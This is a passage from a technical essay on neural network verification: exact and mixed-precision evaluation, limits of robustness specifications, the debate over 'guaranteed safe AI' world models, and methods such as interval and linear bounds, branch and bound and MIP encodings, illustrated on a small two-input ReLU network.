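The terms 100 and −99 sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 199, so a relative error of 0.1% in each term can become a relative error of about 20% in the sum.

Their algorithm first computes a whole layer in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with only four binary digits in the significand. It then estimates the condition numbers of the dot products and recomputes those whose condition number exceeds a chosen threshold in float16. Calculating the sums of absolute values would take as much computation as another pass through the network. The researchers noticed that these sums vary far less than the dot products, so they treat the sums as constant. For ReLU, the algorithm then recomputes the dot products that are positive and not too large.

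The experiments ran networks with three to eight layers on 10,000 inputs each from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST. With ReLU, between 77% and 90% of the condition numbers were zero on average, and the algorithm never recomputed more than a quarter of the dot products. With a low enough threshold, it matched the accuracy of a network that used float16 throughout. For networks with tanh, a smooth activation whose values lie between −1 and 1, recomputing about 30% of the dot products gave better accuracy than FP8 but did not reach that of float16.

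The savings are estimates, since El arar and colleagues simulated FP8 in software. They assume FP8 takes half as much compute as float16, so recomputing 20% of the dot products brings the total to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of a float16 run, a saving of 30%. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (Mary, 2026), a set of slides on the same work, gives an expected saving of 40%. That figure fits a calculation in which the recomputed dot products skip the FP8 pass, but the algorithm needs that pass to identify which dot products to recompute.

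Like a filter, this method makes a quick first attempt and then a more careful one, but it doesn't certify its results. It estimates the condition numbers from FP8 results, and FP8 sometimes turns a slightly positive dot product into a negative one. When that happens, the algorithm keeps a zero that it should have recomputed. A certified filter could still repeat only the sensitive dot products, provided it also bounded the errors in the others.

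### Exponentials and the zero test

Many networks use functions that take exact evaluation beyond rational numbers. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(s)_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_k)).

The program can skip a softmax after the last layer and compare the logits directly, because softmax keeps them in the same order. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax inside their attention layers, where it produces the weights for mixing several vectors. Tanh and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^-x), also contain exponentials. GELU, a common activation in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

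Filters still work for these networks, because a program can compute each exponential inside an interval as narrow as it likes and so settle the sign of any margin that isn't zero. As with square roots, the difficulty is with exact ties. Consider a network whose margin is

2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 − tanh(x).

This is zero for every x, because both 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 and tanh(x) equal (t − 1)/(t + 1) with t = e^(2x). An interval calculation to a thousand digits would only show that the margin is smaller than about 10^-1000. Rational networks have a smallest possible non-zero margin, such as 2^-430 above, but nobody knows a general bound of this kind for nested exponentials.

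In the simplest case, a network with a single tanh layer and rational weights, a program can check algebraically whether the output is exactly zero. It multiplies out the denominators, collects terms with the same exponent and checks whether every coefficient cancels. This works because the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that a sum of exponentials with different rational exponents and non-zero rational coefficients is never zero. With a second tanh layer, the exponents themselves contain exponentials, and the theorem no longer applies.

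Schanuel's conjecture would fill this gap for exponentials. It states that if n complex numbers z_1, …, z_n are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z_1, …, z_n, e^(z_1), …, e^(z_n) are algebraically independent, which means that they satisfy no non-trivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly, every equation between exponentials follows from algebra and rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. A program could then alternate between narrowing the interval and searching for an algebraic proof that the margin is zero, and one of the two would always succeed. If the conjecture is false, such a program might run forever on some input, but it would not return a wrong sign. The conjecture covers a widely used tanh approximation of GELU but not the exact form, which uses the normal distribution function, an integral that exponentials and algebra can't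 express.

Related results concern whole regions of inputs, a harder problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm can decide every verification query for networks with activations such as sigmoid and tanh if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists is an open problem. *Verisig* (2018) notes that Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would imply that it does.

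For a single input, the practical consequences are small. A program can stop at a chosen precision and report that the margin is either zero or smaller than, say, 10^-1000. Someone who relies on the prediction should treat both cases as a tie.

### Results about what computers cannot compute

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can compute a classifier on a connected set of real inputs, such as all the points between 0 and 1, unless the classifier gives every input the same class. This does not contradict the exact evaluation of ReLU networks, because the theorem concerns a different kind of input.

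In their setting, the program reads a real number as a sequence of increasingly accurate rational approximations and must output a class after finitely many of them. If the class changes at 0.5 and the input is exactly 0.5, every approximation is also consistent with inputs slightly to either side, so the program can never safely output a class. This problem doesn't arise for a float32 input, because it has finitely many digits and the program reads all of them. It also doesn't arise when there is a gap between the classes. For example, if one class covers 0 to 1 and the other covers 2 to 3, the program only has to compare the input with 1.5.

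Boche and colleagues show that on a connected domain no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether the program might fail on it, unless the original function was already computable to the required accuracy. A partial warning is possible. For the sign function, a program can confirm its answer for any nonzero number by reading enough digits, but at zero it reads forever. The network filter behaves the same way when its input arrives as a series of approximations.

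They also prove that for any learning algorithm with a fixed number of training examples, there is a network that the algorithm can't reconstruct exactly from any set of that many examples. This obstacle disappears if the learned network only has to match the training examples within a fixed error. Discrete versions of both problems, in which inputs and weights come from a fixed grid, largely avoid the barriers. But no algorithm can always decide which grid value a real number should receive, so the difficulty moves to converting measurements into digits.

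Other well-known results concern finding a network rather than evaluating it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied image reconstruction, in which a program recovers an image from indirect measurements such as a medical scanner's. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), they established that suitable networks can be computed under some conditions but not others. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) deals with the same family of problems. For classification, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable ones exist. These theorems do not prevent anyone from evaluating a trained ReLU network exactly on a stored input.

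### Using the exact answer

An exact evaluation gives a reference value that doesn't depend on hardware or software versions. The VNN-COMP organisers could compute a ReLU network's exact margin alongside their ONNX Runtime check to determine whether a counterexample is valid for the real-arithmetic network. The two checks would give different results at (1, 2^-25).

The filter also identifies near-ties, the inputs on which rounding could change the class. The bound γ_n holds for every order of summation, so if the computed margin is well over twice the combined error bound, any program that uses the same number format and rounds each operation separately to nearest will choose the same class. When the margin is smaller, knowing the exact class is not enough to predict which class a particular deployed program will return.

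An exact answer at one input does not extend to neighbouring inputs either. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most one step in either direction gives up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. Even on a single input, the exact answer can be wrong, as it is for the two-input network at (−1, 0.5).

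## Assumptions that hold for geometric inputs and fail for learned models

Exact arithmetic removes rounding error from a network's computation. But geometry libraries also depend on conditions largely unrelated to arithmetic, such as inputs that can be treated as exact and problems with defined answers. Most of these conditions fail for learned models, some with more harmful effects than others, although a few applications, such as aircraft collision avoidance, largely meet them.

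### Inputs that are measurements

A point in a convex hull program is defined by its coordinates. An image file records the light that reached a sensor, and a second photograph taken from the same spot a moment later will differ in many pixels. If an exact evaluation proves that one photograph of a stop sign has a positive margin for "stop sign", the proof covers only that array of pixel values, which the camera will probably never produce again.

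Treating measured inputs as exact usually does little harm in geometry. If every recorded point is within a centimetre of its true position, the convex hull of the recorded points is within a centimetre of the true hull everywhere, although its list of corners may differ. A class label, however, can't change by a small amount, so the label computed exactly for the recorded image may be wrong for an image one grey level away.

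Yap's other remedy, replacing each measured point with a small ball, carries over to networks, where it becomes robustness. A small ball describes sensor noise fairly well if an engineer knows how large the noise can get, but it doesn't cover changes such as a moved camera, a shadow or dirt on the lens. For example, if a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes from 0 to 255 or back, yet a person would hardly notice. If distance is measured as the largest change in any pixel, a ball wide enough to include the shifted picture also includes every other image with the same dimensions.

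### Answers without a definition

Yap calls a computation geometric when a consistency condition ties its discrete output to its numbers. For a convex hull, the condition is that no input point lies outside any edge. A program can check a hull against this condition without knowing how the hull was computed. Yap lists matrix multiplication among the problems that are not geometric. A classifier mostly multiplies matrices and then outputs a label, and nobody has a condition that connects the label "stop sign" to the pixels. People would disagree about how to label some images in which a branch hides half of the sign or the sign appears on a T-shirt.

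Robustness does not require a definition of the right answer, but it assumes that a small change never alters that answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN and collected its counterexamples, which are images within the permitted distance of the original that the network classifies differently. Then they asked whether a domain expert would call each new classification a mistake. In one case, the verifier had altered a handwritten 0 until it also looked like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. They count such cases as false positives.

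Thousands of images were too many for people to judge, so the team replaced the expert with an ensemble of other networks. The ensemble had nine networks for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and a label counted as acceptable if roughly 30% of them predicted it. The team then checked the ensemble's labels by hand for one network from each dataset.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
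| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| Total after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts work out to 11.4%, which is consistent with the 88.63% it reports as genuine mistakes. The ensemble was a poor substitute for a person, since it missed more than half of the false positives the team found by hand. The manual check covered only two of the nine combinations of network and distance, and the paper mentions no outside expert.

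Even so, around nine in ten of the checked counterexamples were real mistakes, so robustness is a reasonable proxy for correctness at these distances. In the remaining cases, to be certified, a network would have to keep classifying an image as a 0 when a person could just as well read it as a 6.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, under which the network may return any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. For the MNIST network in the table, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples. Across all six MNIST runs, the verifier could certify 1,682 images, up from 1,572. But nine other networks now determine which labels count as correct, so a proof shows agreement with them.

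Learning the definition from data instead produces another learned model, with most of the problems of the original. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach for reward functions, which score how desirable an outcome is. Even unlimited data of most kinds fits several reward functions, and people usually can't interpret the one a program learns. A measurable substitute for a vague idea like "harm" may also stop working well once a system starts optimising for it.

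### Weights with no true value

A network's weights are exact numbers in a file, just as coordinates are. But they come from a training run that usually starts with random numbers, and another run would produce different weights. There is no true set of weights for them to approximate. In the two-input network, for example, doubling both weights that lead into h1 and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(2a) = 2·ReLU(a).

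Different weights can also agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0.5) with label A and (1, −0.5) with label B. The two-input network has the margin 2·x2 at both points and classifies both correctly. So would a network with the margin

2·x2 + (x1 − 1)/2,

which takes the same values whenever x1 is 1. At (3, −0.4), however, the two-input network has a margin of −0.8 and predicts B, while the other has a margin of +0.2 and predicts A. Exact arithmetic confirms both signs and gives no reason to prefer either network.

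Evaluating a network exactly as its weights specify still has practical value. Once training ends, every copy of the file is identical, and an engineer can use exact evaluation to tell whether a bad prediction came from rounding or from the weights, though not to measure error on the task. Dropping the last few digits of a surveyor's coordinates usually makes the convex hull less accurate, but rounding float32 weights to float16 produces a slightly different function, whose accuracy on new images can go down, stay the same or even go up.

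### Layers without specifications

The correctness proof of a hull program combines facts that make sense separately, one about the orientation predicate and one about convex polygons.

The individual parts of a neural network have only arithmetic specifications. If every dot product and ReLU is exact, the program computes the real-arithmetic network exactly, but this doesn't prove that the network recognizes stop signs correctly. No one can say what a particular hidden neuron should return for a given photograph, so there is no lemma to prove about its role in recognition.

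Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques that start with a requirement on a complete system and infer a contract for each component, meaning a condition that the component must satisfy for the system to work. For the hidden layer of the two-input network, the requirement "A beats B" becomes the contract h1 > h2. The contract may help divide up the verification, but it restates the original requirement, so it provides no independent evidence that the layer does something sensible.

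Contracts are more useful for larger components. A self-driving car has a camera network, a planner and brakes, and engineers can specify a safe distance for the car even though they can't define correct object detection. They might then require the camera network to report every obstacle within 40 metres in less than half a second. If they assume the network meets that contract, they can prove that the planner and brakes maintain the safe distance. Proving that the network meets it would require defining an obstacle in terms of pixels, the only form in which the network receives it. The system-level requirement clearly defines failure as a collision, but the camera network remains unproved.

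### Ordinary inputs near a decision boundary

Yap describes degeneracy as a discontinuity, where an arbitrarily small change in the input changes the structure of the answer. Seidel's version of symbolic perturbation takes a known nondegenerate input a* and replaces the input a with a + εa*, where ε is infinitely small. Every predicate then has a nonzero sign. The program may have to clean up the output, for instance by removing a zero-length edge from a Voronoi diagram, but the result is acceptable whichever way the perturbation breaks ties.

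Exact ties between logits are just as easy to settle by convention. Near-ties are harder, and for some networks they are common. In the smallest MNIST network that Afzal and colleagues report on, the decision boundary passes close to most of the handwritten digits tested. Of the 993 images in their totals, the verifier found an image that the network classified differently within a distance of 0.03 for 695 (70%) and within 0.05 for 881 (89%). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.03 allows each pixel to change by at most seven of its 255 grey levels.

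Such a network can still classify well in daily use, because verification considers the worst possible perturbation, which noise rarely resembles. For example, if the margin is a linear function of 784 pixels and every weight is +1 or −1, changing each pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 784 × 0.03, about 23.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the margin typically changes by only √784 × 0.03 = 0.84. Random noise of this size is therefore very unlikely to overcome a margin of 5, but an attacker who chooses the signs can do so easily.

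Geometric programs can also remove near-degeneracies. Yap describes some that actually move spheres or polyhedral surfaces by small random amounts until none remain. This works when a slightly displaced model serves as well as the original. Moving an image away from a decision boundary, however, requires choosing a side, which is already classifying it. A program can return "uncertain" instead, but if its answers must hold under every change of up to 0.03, it would have to do so for at least 695 of those 993 digits.

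### Pixels and tokens

Text meets the geometric assumption of exact input better than survey measurements do, because a typed sentence contains no measurement noise. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Stored images also draw on a finite set of values, since each pixel has one of 256 levels per colour. In principle, a program could therefore test every input instead of relying on proofs.

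Counting rules this out almost immediately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts that are 20 tokens long is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^1862 years to test them all. Testing only the neighbours of one image doesn't help much, since a CIFAR-10 image has up to 3^3072 variants, or about 10^1466, in which each colour value changes by at most one.

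For text, very small neighbourhoods are manageable. The following counts are for replacing tokens in a 20-token text, and the times assume a program that evaluates 1,000 texts per second.

| Tokens replaced | Number of texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,980 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 4.7 × 10^11 | 15 years |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 4.5 million years |

A program can check every single-token replacement exhaustively, without a verifier. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" differ in one word, while "The patient's temperature is normal" means nearly the same as the second sentence and shares few words with it. A fever classifier whose output stays the same under every one-word replacement must misclassify one of the first two sentences.

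Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a language model substitutes for tokens. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". Swapping one for the other changes a single vector, perhaps only slightly, but reverses the meaning of the sentence. Adding "Please" to the start of an instruction leaves the request the same but shifts every later token by one position, so nearly all the vectors differ in a position-by-position comparison.

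Embedding space is also almost entirely empty, since only 50,000 of its points correspond to tokens. A small enough ball around each vector in a sentence contains no other token, so a robustness proof for those balls covers only the original sentence. Larger balls take in whichever tokens are nearest, even those with the opposite meaning.

Images have a milder version of this problem. A verifier that treats pixels as real numbers may report a counterexample with a grey level of 100.3, which an 8-bit image cannot store. Rounding it to 100 may restore the correct class. A proof over all real values still applies to stored images, because the stored levels are among the values it covers.

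People can also define a neighbourhood of texts by listing acceptable replacements for each word. Five replacements for each of 20 words give 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, variants, a well-defined set that is too large to test exhaustively. A proof covering this set is useful only if the replacements suit the sentence. For example, "shore" can replace "bank" in a sentence about a river but not in one about a loan. The discreteness of text solves the measurement problem, but people still have to define the right answer.

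### Where a specification does exist

The ACAS Xu networks are unusual because they approximate a known function. Engineers first computed a large table that scores the possible steering advisories for a grid of encounters between two aircraft, then trained the networks as a compact replacement for it. The table can therefore serve as a specification that requires the network, at each grid point, to choose an advisory whose score in the table is the best or close to it. A program can check this entry by entry. Between grid points, someone has to choose an interpolation rule, and the proof has to cover whole regions. The table depends on a model of how aircraft move and on how heavily its designers penalized a false alarm compared with a near miss, so a network that matches the table perfectly will reproduce any mistakes in either.

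Other specifications cover only one aspect of the behaviour. Monotonicity requires that raising a given input never lowers the output. For example, a bank might want an applicant's credit score never to fall when their income rises and everything else stays the same. The two-input network has this property for x2 and its margin m. Raising x2 can't lower h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and can't raise h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), so it can't lower m = h1 − h2. This holds for every input, and also for the float32 program, because rounding to nearest never reverses the order of two numbers. But a monotonic network can still give an unwanted answer, and this one returns a tie at (−1, 0.5), where its users wanted A.

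The third case is controllers, which are programs that steer a physical system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in controller design, and their examples include keeping a drone inside a safe region. Such a requirement concerns what happens to the drone, but a network only outputs commands, so something has to connect those commands to the drone's behavior.

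### Specifying effects through a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to generalize that connection. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only handle statements that relate inputs to outputs.

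A car in a lane shows how this works. Let x be the car's distance from the lane's centre in metres, and let the specification be that x stays between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller applies a correction u and the wind adds a push d:

x_new = x + u + d.

The world model consists of this equation and the assumption that d is always between −0.5 and 0.5. A network with two ReLUs can compute u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x), which equals −x/2. The new position is then x/2 + d, whose size is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if the car is in its lane. A car that starts in its lane therefore stays there at every later step. Under this world model, the requirement about the road becomes a property of the network that a verifier can check, namely that x + u(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

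The result depends on the assumed wind limit. If the car is at x = 1 and a gust pushes it by 0.6, it ends up at 1.1, outside the lane, even though the proof is still valid for the model. An engineer could assume stronger wind, but if the model allows pushes of more than one metre in either direction, the possible positions after a single step span more than the whole permitted range, so no controller can pass.

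World models can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, it should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At one step per second, an hour is 3,600 steps, so this bound is 99.6% when ε is one in a million but only about 70% when ε is one in ten thousand.

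Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. They also rank specifications, up to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Keeping a car in its lane is near the manageable end. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they concede that the world model would have to be very detailed, since harm depends on what people do with the advice. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from it, which is difficult when its workings are opaque.

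### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mainly objects that the proposal's proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, as quoted in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). For example, he says engineers verified the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. He also argues that advocates promise failure rates of 0%.

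Agustin Martinez Suñé replied that the approach doesn't depend on a 0% failure rate, because a specification may include probabilities of harm. This is consistent with Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which allows probabilistic bounds. But a bound of 1% also holds only in the model, so the objection about reality remains.

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that an imprecise model is enough if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The limit on the wind, for example, holds without anyone predicting individual gusts. She adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a cautious backup system when they diverge.

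The central question is whether useful overapproximations exist for complicated systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original proposal was drafted and was offered co-authorship, replied to Ammann that the claim that they do is "risible". In terms of the lane example, he expects any limit that really covers the wind to be so wide that nothing passes verification. He likes the idea of monitoring but finds it odd here, since it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems too strong. A conditional guarantee gives engineers a good reason to monitor the condition, although a monitor may detect a gust of 0.6 only after the car has left its lane.

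The clearest test case is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make a dangerous virus. Ammann summarises Dickson as holding that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. Ammann instead proposes modelling how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the sequence if any pair could let the virus in. Because this is an overapproximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only infection, so it could miss a sequence that codes for a toxin. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology such proposals need is far beyond the state of the art, partly because it would involve quantum chemistry.

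Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responded to the talk that he had never wanted a program to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would make that difficult judgement and list the permitted sequences, and the machine would reject all others. Like the collision avoidance table, this specification is finite and easy to check.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists already understand well. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed domains like these to show that the approach is feasible, but use the risks of general AI systems to show that it is important. Ammann's reply does not resolve this mismatch, though she argues that securing infrastructure would reduce the damage a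 rogue system could do.

She also agrees with him that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and says the guarantees were never meant to cover them. Omohundro's version places a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The system must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof. In the lane example, the gatekeeper could accept any correction u that puts x + u between −0.5 and 0.5, and otherwise apply −x/2 itself. The network that proposes u could then be any size, and nobody would have to verify it. But the gatekeeper needs to know x, and a car may have to estimate x from camera images with another network, which recognises lane markings and has no complete specification.

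## Proving a property for every input in a region

A robustness query gives a verifier an input x*, the class A that the network predicts there, and a distance ε. The verifier tries to prove that the network scores A higher than every other class for all inputs within ε of x*. Most queries use the maximum norm, which measures distance as the largest change in any single component. The region is then a square in two dimensions and a 3,072-dimensional box for a CIFAR-10 image.

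The two-input network predicts A at (1, 0.5) with a margin of 1.0. The property there is

m(x1, x2) > 0 whenever |x1 − 1| ≤ ε and |x2 − 0.5| ≤ ε.

For a network this small, the minimum margin is easy to find by hand. It lies along the bottom edge of the square, where x2 = 0.5 − ε and m = 2·x2 = 1 − 2ε, so the property holds for every ε below 0.5. With thousands of ReLUs, nobody can find the minimum this way, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the margin may become negative somewhere or the bound may be too loose.

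Many tools first look for a counterexample, often with projected gradient descent. This method changes the input in small steps that lower the margin, and moves it back into the region whenever it leaves. At ε = 0.6, it would lower x2 to the edge of the square at −0.1, where m = −0.2 and the network predicts B. If the search finds nothing, the tool tries to prove the property, usually for the network in real arithmetic.

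### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method is interval arithmetic. Geometry libraries use it to enclose rounding errors, but here the intervals enclose all the inputs in the region. At ε = 0.3, x1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8. This gives

x1 + x2 in [0.9, 2.1], so h1 is in [0.9, 2.1],

x1 − x2 in [−0.1, 1.1], so h2 is in [0, 1.1],

and the margin h1 − h2 is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.4.

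The bound is loose because it combines two values that can't occur together. h1 is 0.9 only when x1 is 0.7, and h2 is 1.1 only when x1 is 1.3. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x1, so the bounds get looser with each layer. In the ten-layer network with random weights, each layer multiplied the rounding bound by about 13, and it widens the intervals by at least the same factor. After ten layers they are about a hundred billion times wider.

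### Linear bounds

A linear relaxation keeps x1 and x2 as symbols. At ε = 0.3, x1 + x2 is always positive, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly, and the neuron is called stable. The other neuron is unstable because its argument a = x1 − x2 can have either sign.

Over the range from −0.1 to 1.1, the graph of ReLU(a) has a bend at zero. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph is a triangle with three sides:

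h2 ≥ 0,  h2 ≥ a,  h2 ≤ (11/12)·(a + 0.1).

The margin is smallest when h2 is largest, so only the third side matters here. Substituting it gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (11/12)·(x1 − x2 + 0.1) = (1/12)·x1 + (23/12)·x2 − 11/120.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at the corner (0.7, 0.2), where the bound is 0.35, which proves the property. The bound is slightly below 0.4 because the triangle allows h2 to be 0.55 at that corner, while the network computes 0.5.

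For deeper networks, linear bound propagation starts at the output and replaces each neuron with a linear bound in terms of the layer before it, until only the inputs remain. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Where a bound uses the lower side of a triangle, that side must be a single line, h ≥ α·a, where α can be any value between 0 and 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the values of α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

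Other tools use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a list of shared error terms, much as affine arithmetic does. A zonotope also gives 0.35 here, because its upper limit on h2 is the same line.

### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.45, x1 − x2 runs from −0.4 to 1.4 and the triangle is larger. The same calculation now gives −0.1 at the corner (0.55, 0.05). The network's actual margin there is +0.1, so the corner is not a counterexample.

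Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 removes the problem:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. The second case's assumption that x1 is at most x2 can also be used to tighten its bound, since both are then at least 0.55 and the margin is at least 1.1. α,β-CROWN feeds split conditions back into its linear bounds in this way, which tightens them, so it needs fewer further splits.

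| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.45 | Proves the property for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Triangle relaxation (ε ≥ 0.25) | 1.25 − 3ε | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Splitting on x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound computes a lower bound for the whole region and stops if it is positive. Otherwise it splits the region on an unstable neuron, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. Once every neuron in a part has a fixed sign, the network is linear there and linear programming finds the exact minimum. The procedure therefore always ends with an answer for ReLU networks.

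A tool can also split the input region, which works well when the network has few inputs. Splitting the square for ε = 0.45 at x2 = 0.5 makes h2 stable in the lower half, where the linear bound is exactly 0.1. In the upper half, even plain interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.05 − 0.95 = 0.1.

### Exact encodings

A verifier can also hand the whole query to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For ε = 0.45, the conditions are the four limits on x1 and x2, the equation h1 = x1 + x2, a choice for the unstable neuron,

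(a ≥ 0 and h2 = a) or (a ≤ 0 and h2 = 0), with a = x1 − x2,

and the negation of the property, h1 − h2 ≤ 0. Both choices lead to a contradiction, so no counterexample exists. The verifier NeuralSAT works in this style. When a combination of neuron signs leads to a contradiction, it records the combination as a new rule, which can rule out many other cases without further work.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) expresses the same choice with a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

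h2 ≥ 0,  h2 ≥ a,  h2 ≤ 1.4·z,  h2 ≤ a + 0.4·(1 − z).

These constraints force h2 = a when z = 1 and h2 = 0 when z = 0. A solver that minimises h1 − h2 under them returns 0.1. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again and the minimum drops to −0.1, at z = 0.5. MIP solvers start from this relaxed problem and then branch on z, so they too use branch and bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN calls a MIP solver after using its own bounds to tighten limits such as −0.4 and 1.4.

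### Why some queries take so long

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of signs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it can have up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them in practice, but no known method does so for every network.

The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, and each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Represent true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" fails only at (0, 1, 0), and the neuron

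ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

returns 1 there and 0 for the other seven combinations. One such neuron per clause lets a network output y1 = 1 − (number of failed clauses).

A verifier lets each input range over all values from 0 to 1, and setting every input to one half would make all of these neurons return 0. A second output therefore adds up

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

over the variables. Between 0 and 1, each term is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A method that quickly answered every such query would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in the class NP. In the other direction, anyone who receives the neuron signs at a counterexample can check them quickly with linear programming. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete.

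Edoardo Manino built a benchmark of 100 such networks for VNN-COMP from formulas with 2 to 100 variables. In 2025, three tools solved all of them, so NP-completeness doesn't make every moderate-sized case hard.

How a network is written also affects the difficulty. At ε = 0.3, h1 is stable, but since h1 = a1, with a1 = x1 + x2, an equivalent network could compute it as

1.5 + ReLU(a1 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − a1).

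This has two unstable neurons, and the triangle relaxation's bound on the margin drops from 0.35 to 0.1, although the function is the same. Relusplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, applies this idea to older queries by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 queries in 2025, and the second-best tool, PyRAT, solved 77.

### The Lipschitz check

A much cheaper test needs only the margin at x* and a Lipschitz constant L of the margin. Moving the input by at most ε changes the margin by at most L·ε, so the property holds if

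m(x*) > L·ε.

For the two-input network, the largest possible change in m per unit of input change, measured in the maximum norm, is 2. Since m(1, 0.5) = 1, this proves robustness for every ε below 0.5, which is the best possible bound.

Finding the smallest valid L is hard for large networks, so the usual substitute is the product of the individual layers' constants. In the maximum norm, the two weight layers each have a constant of 2 and ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product is 4 and the proof only works up to ε = 0.25. With more layers, the product can become so large that the test is useless.

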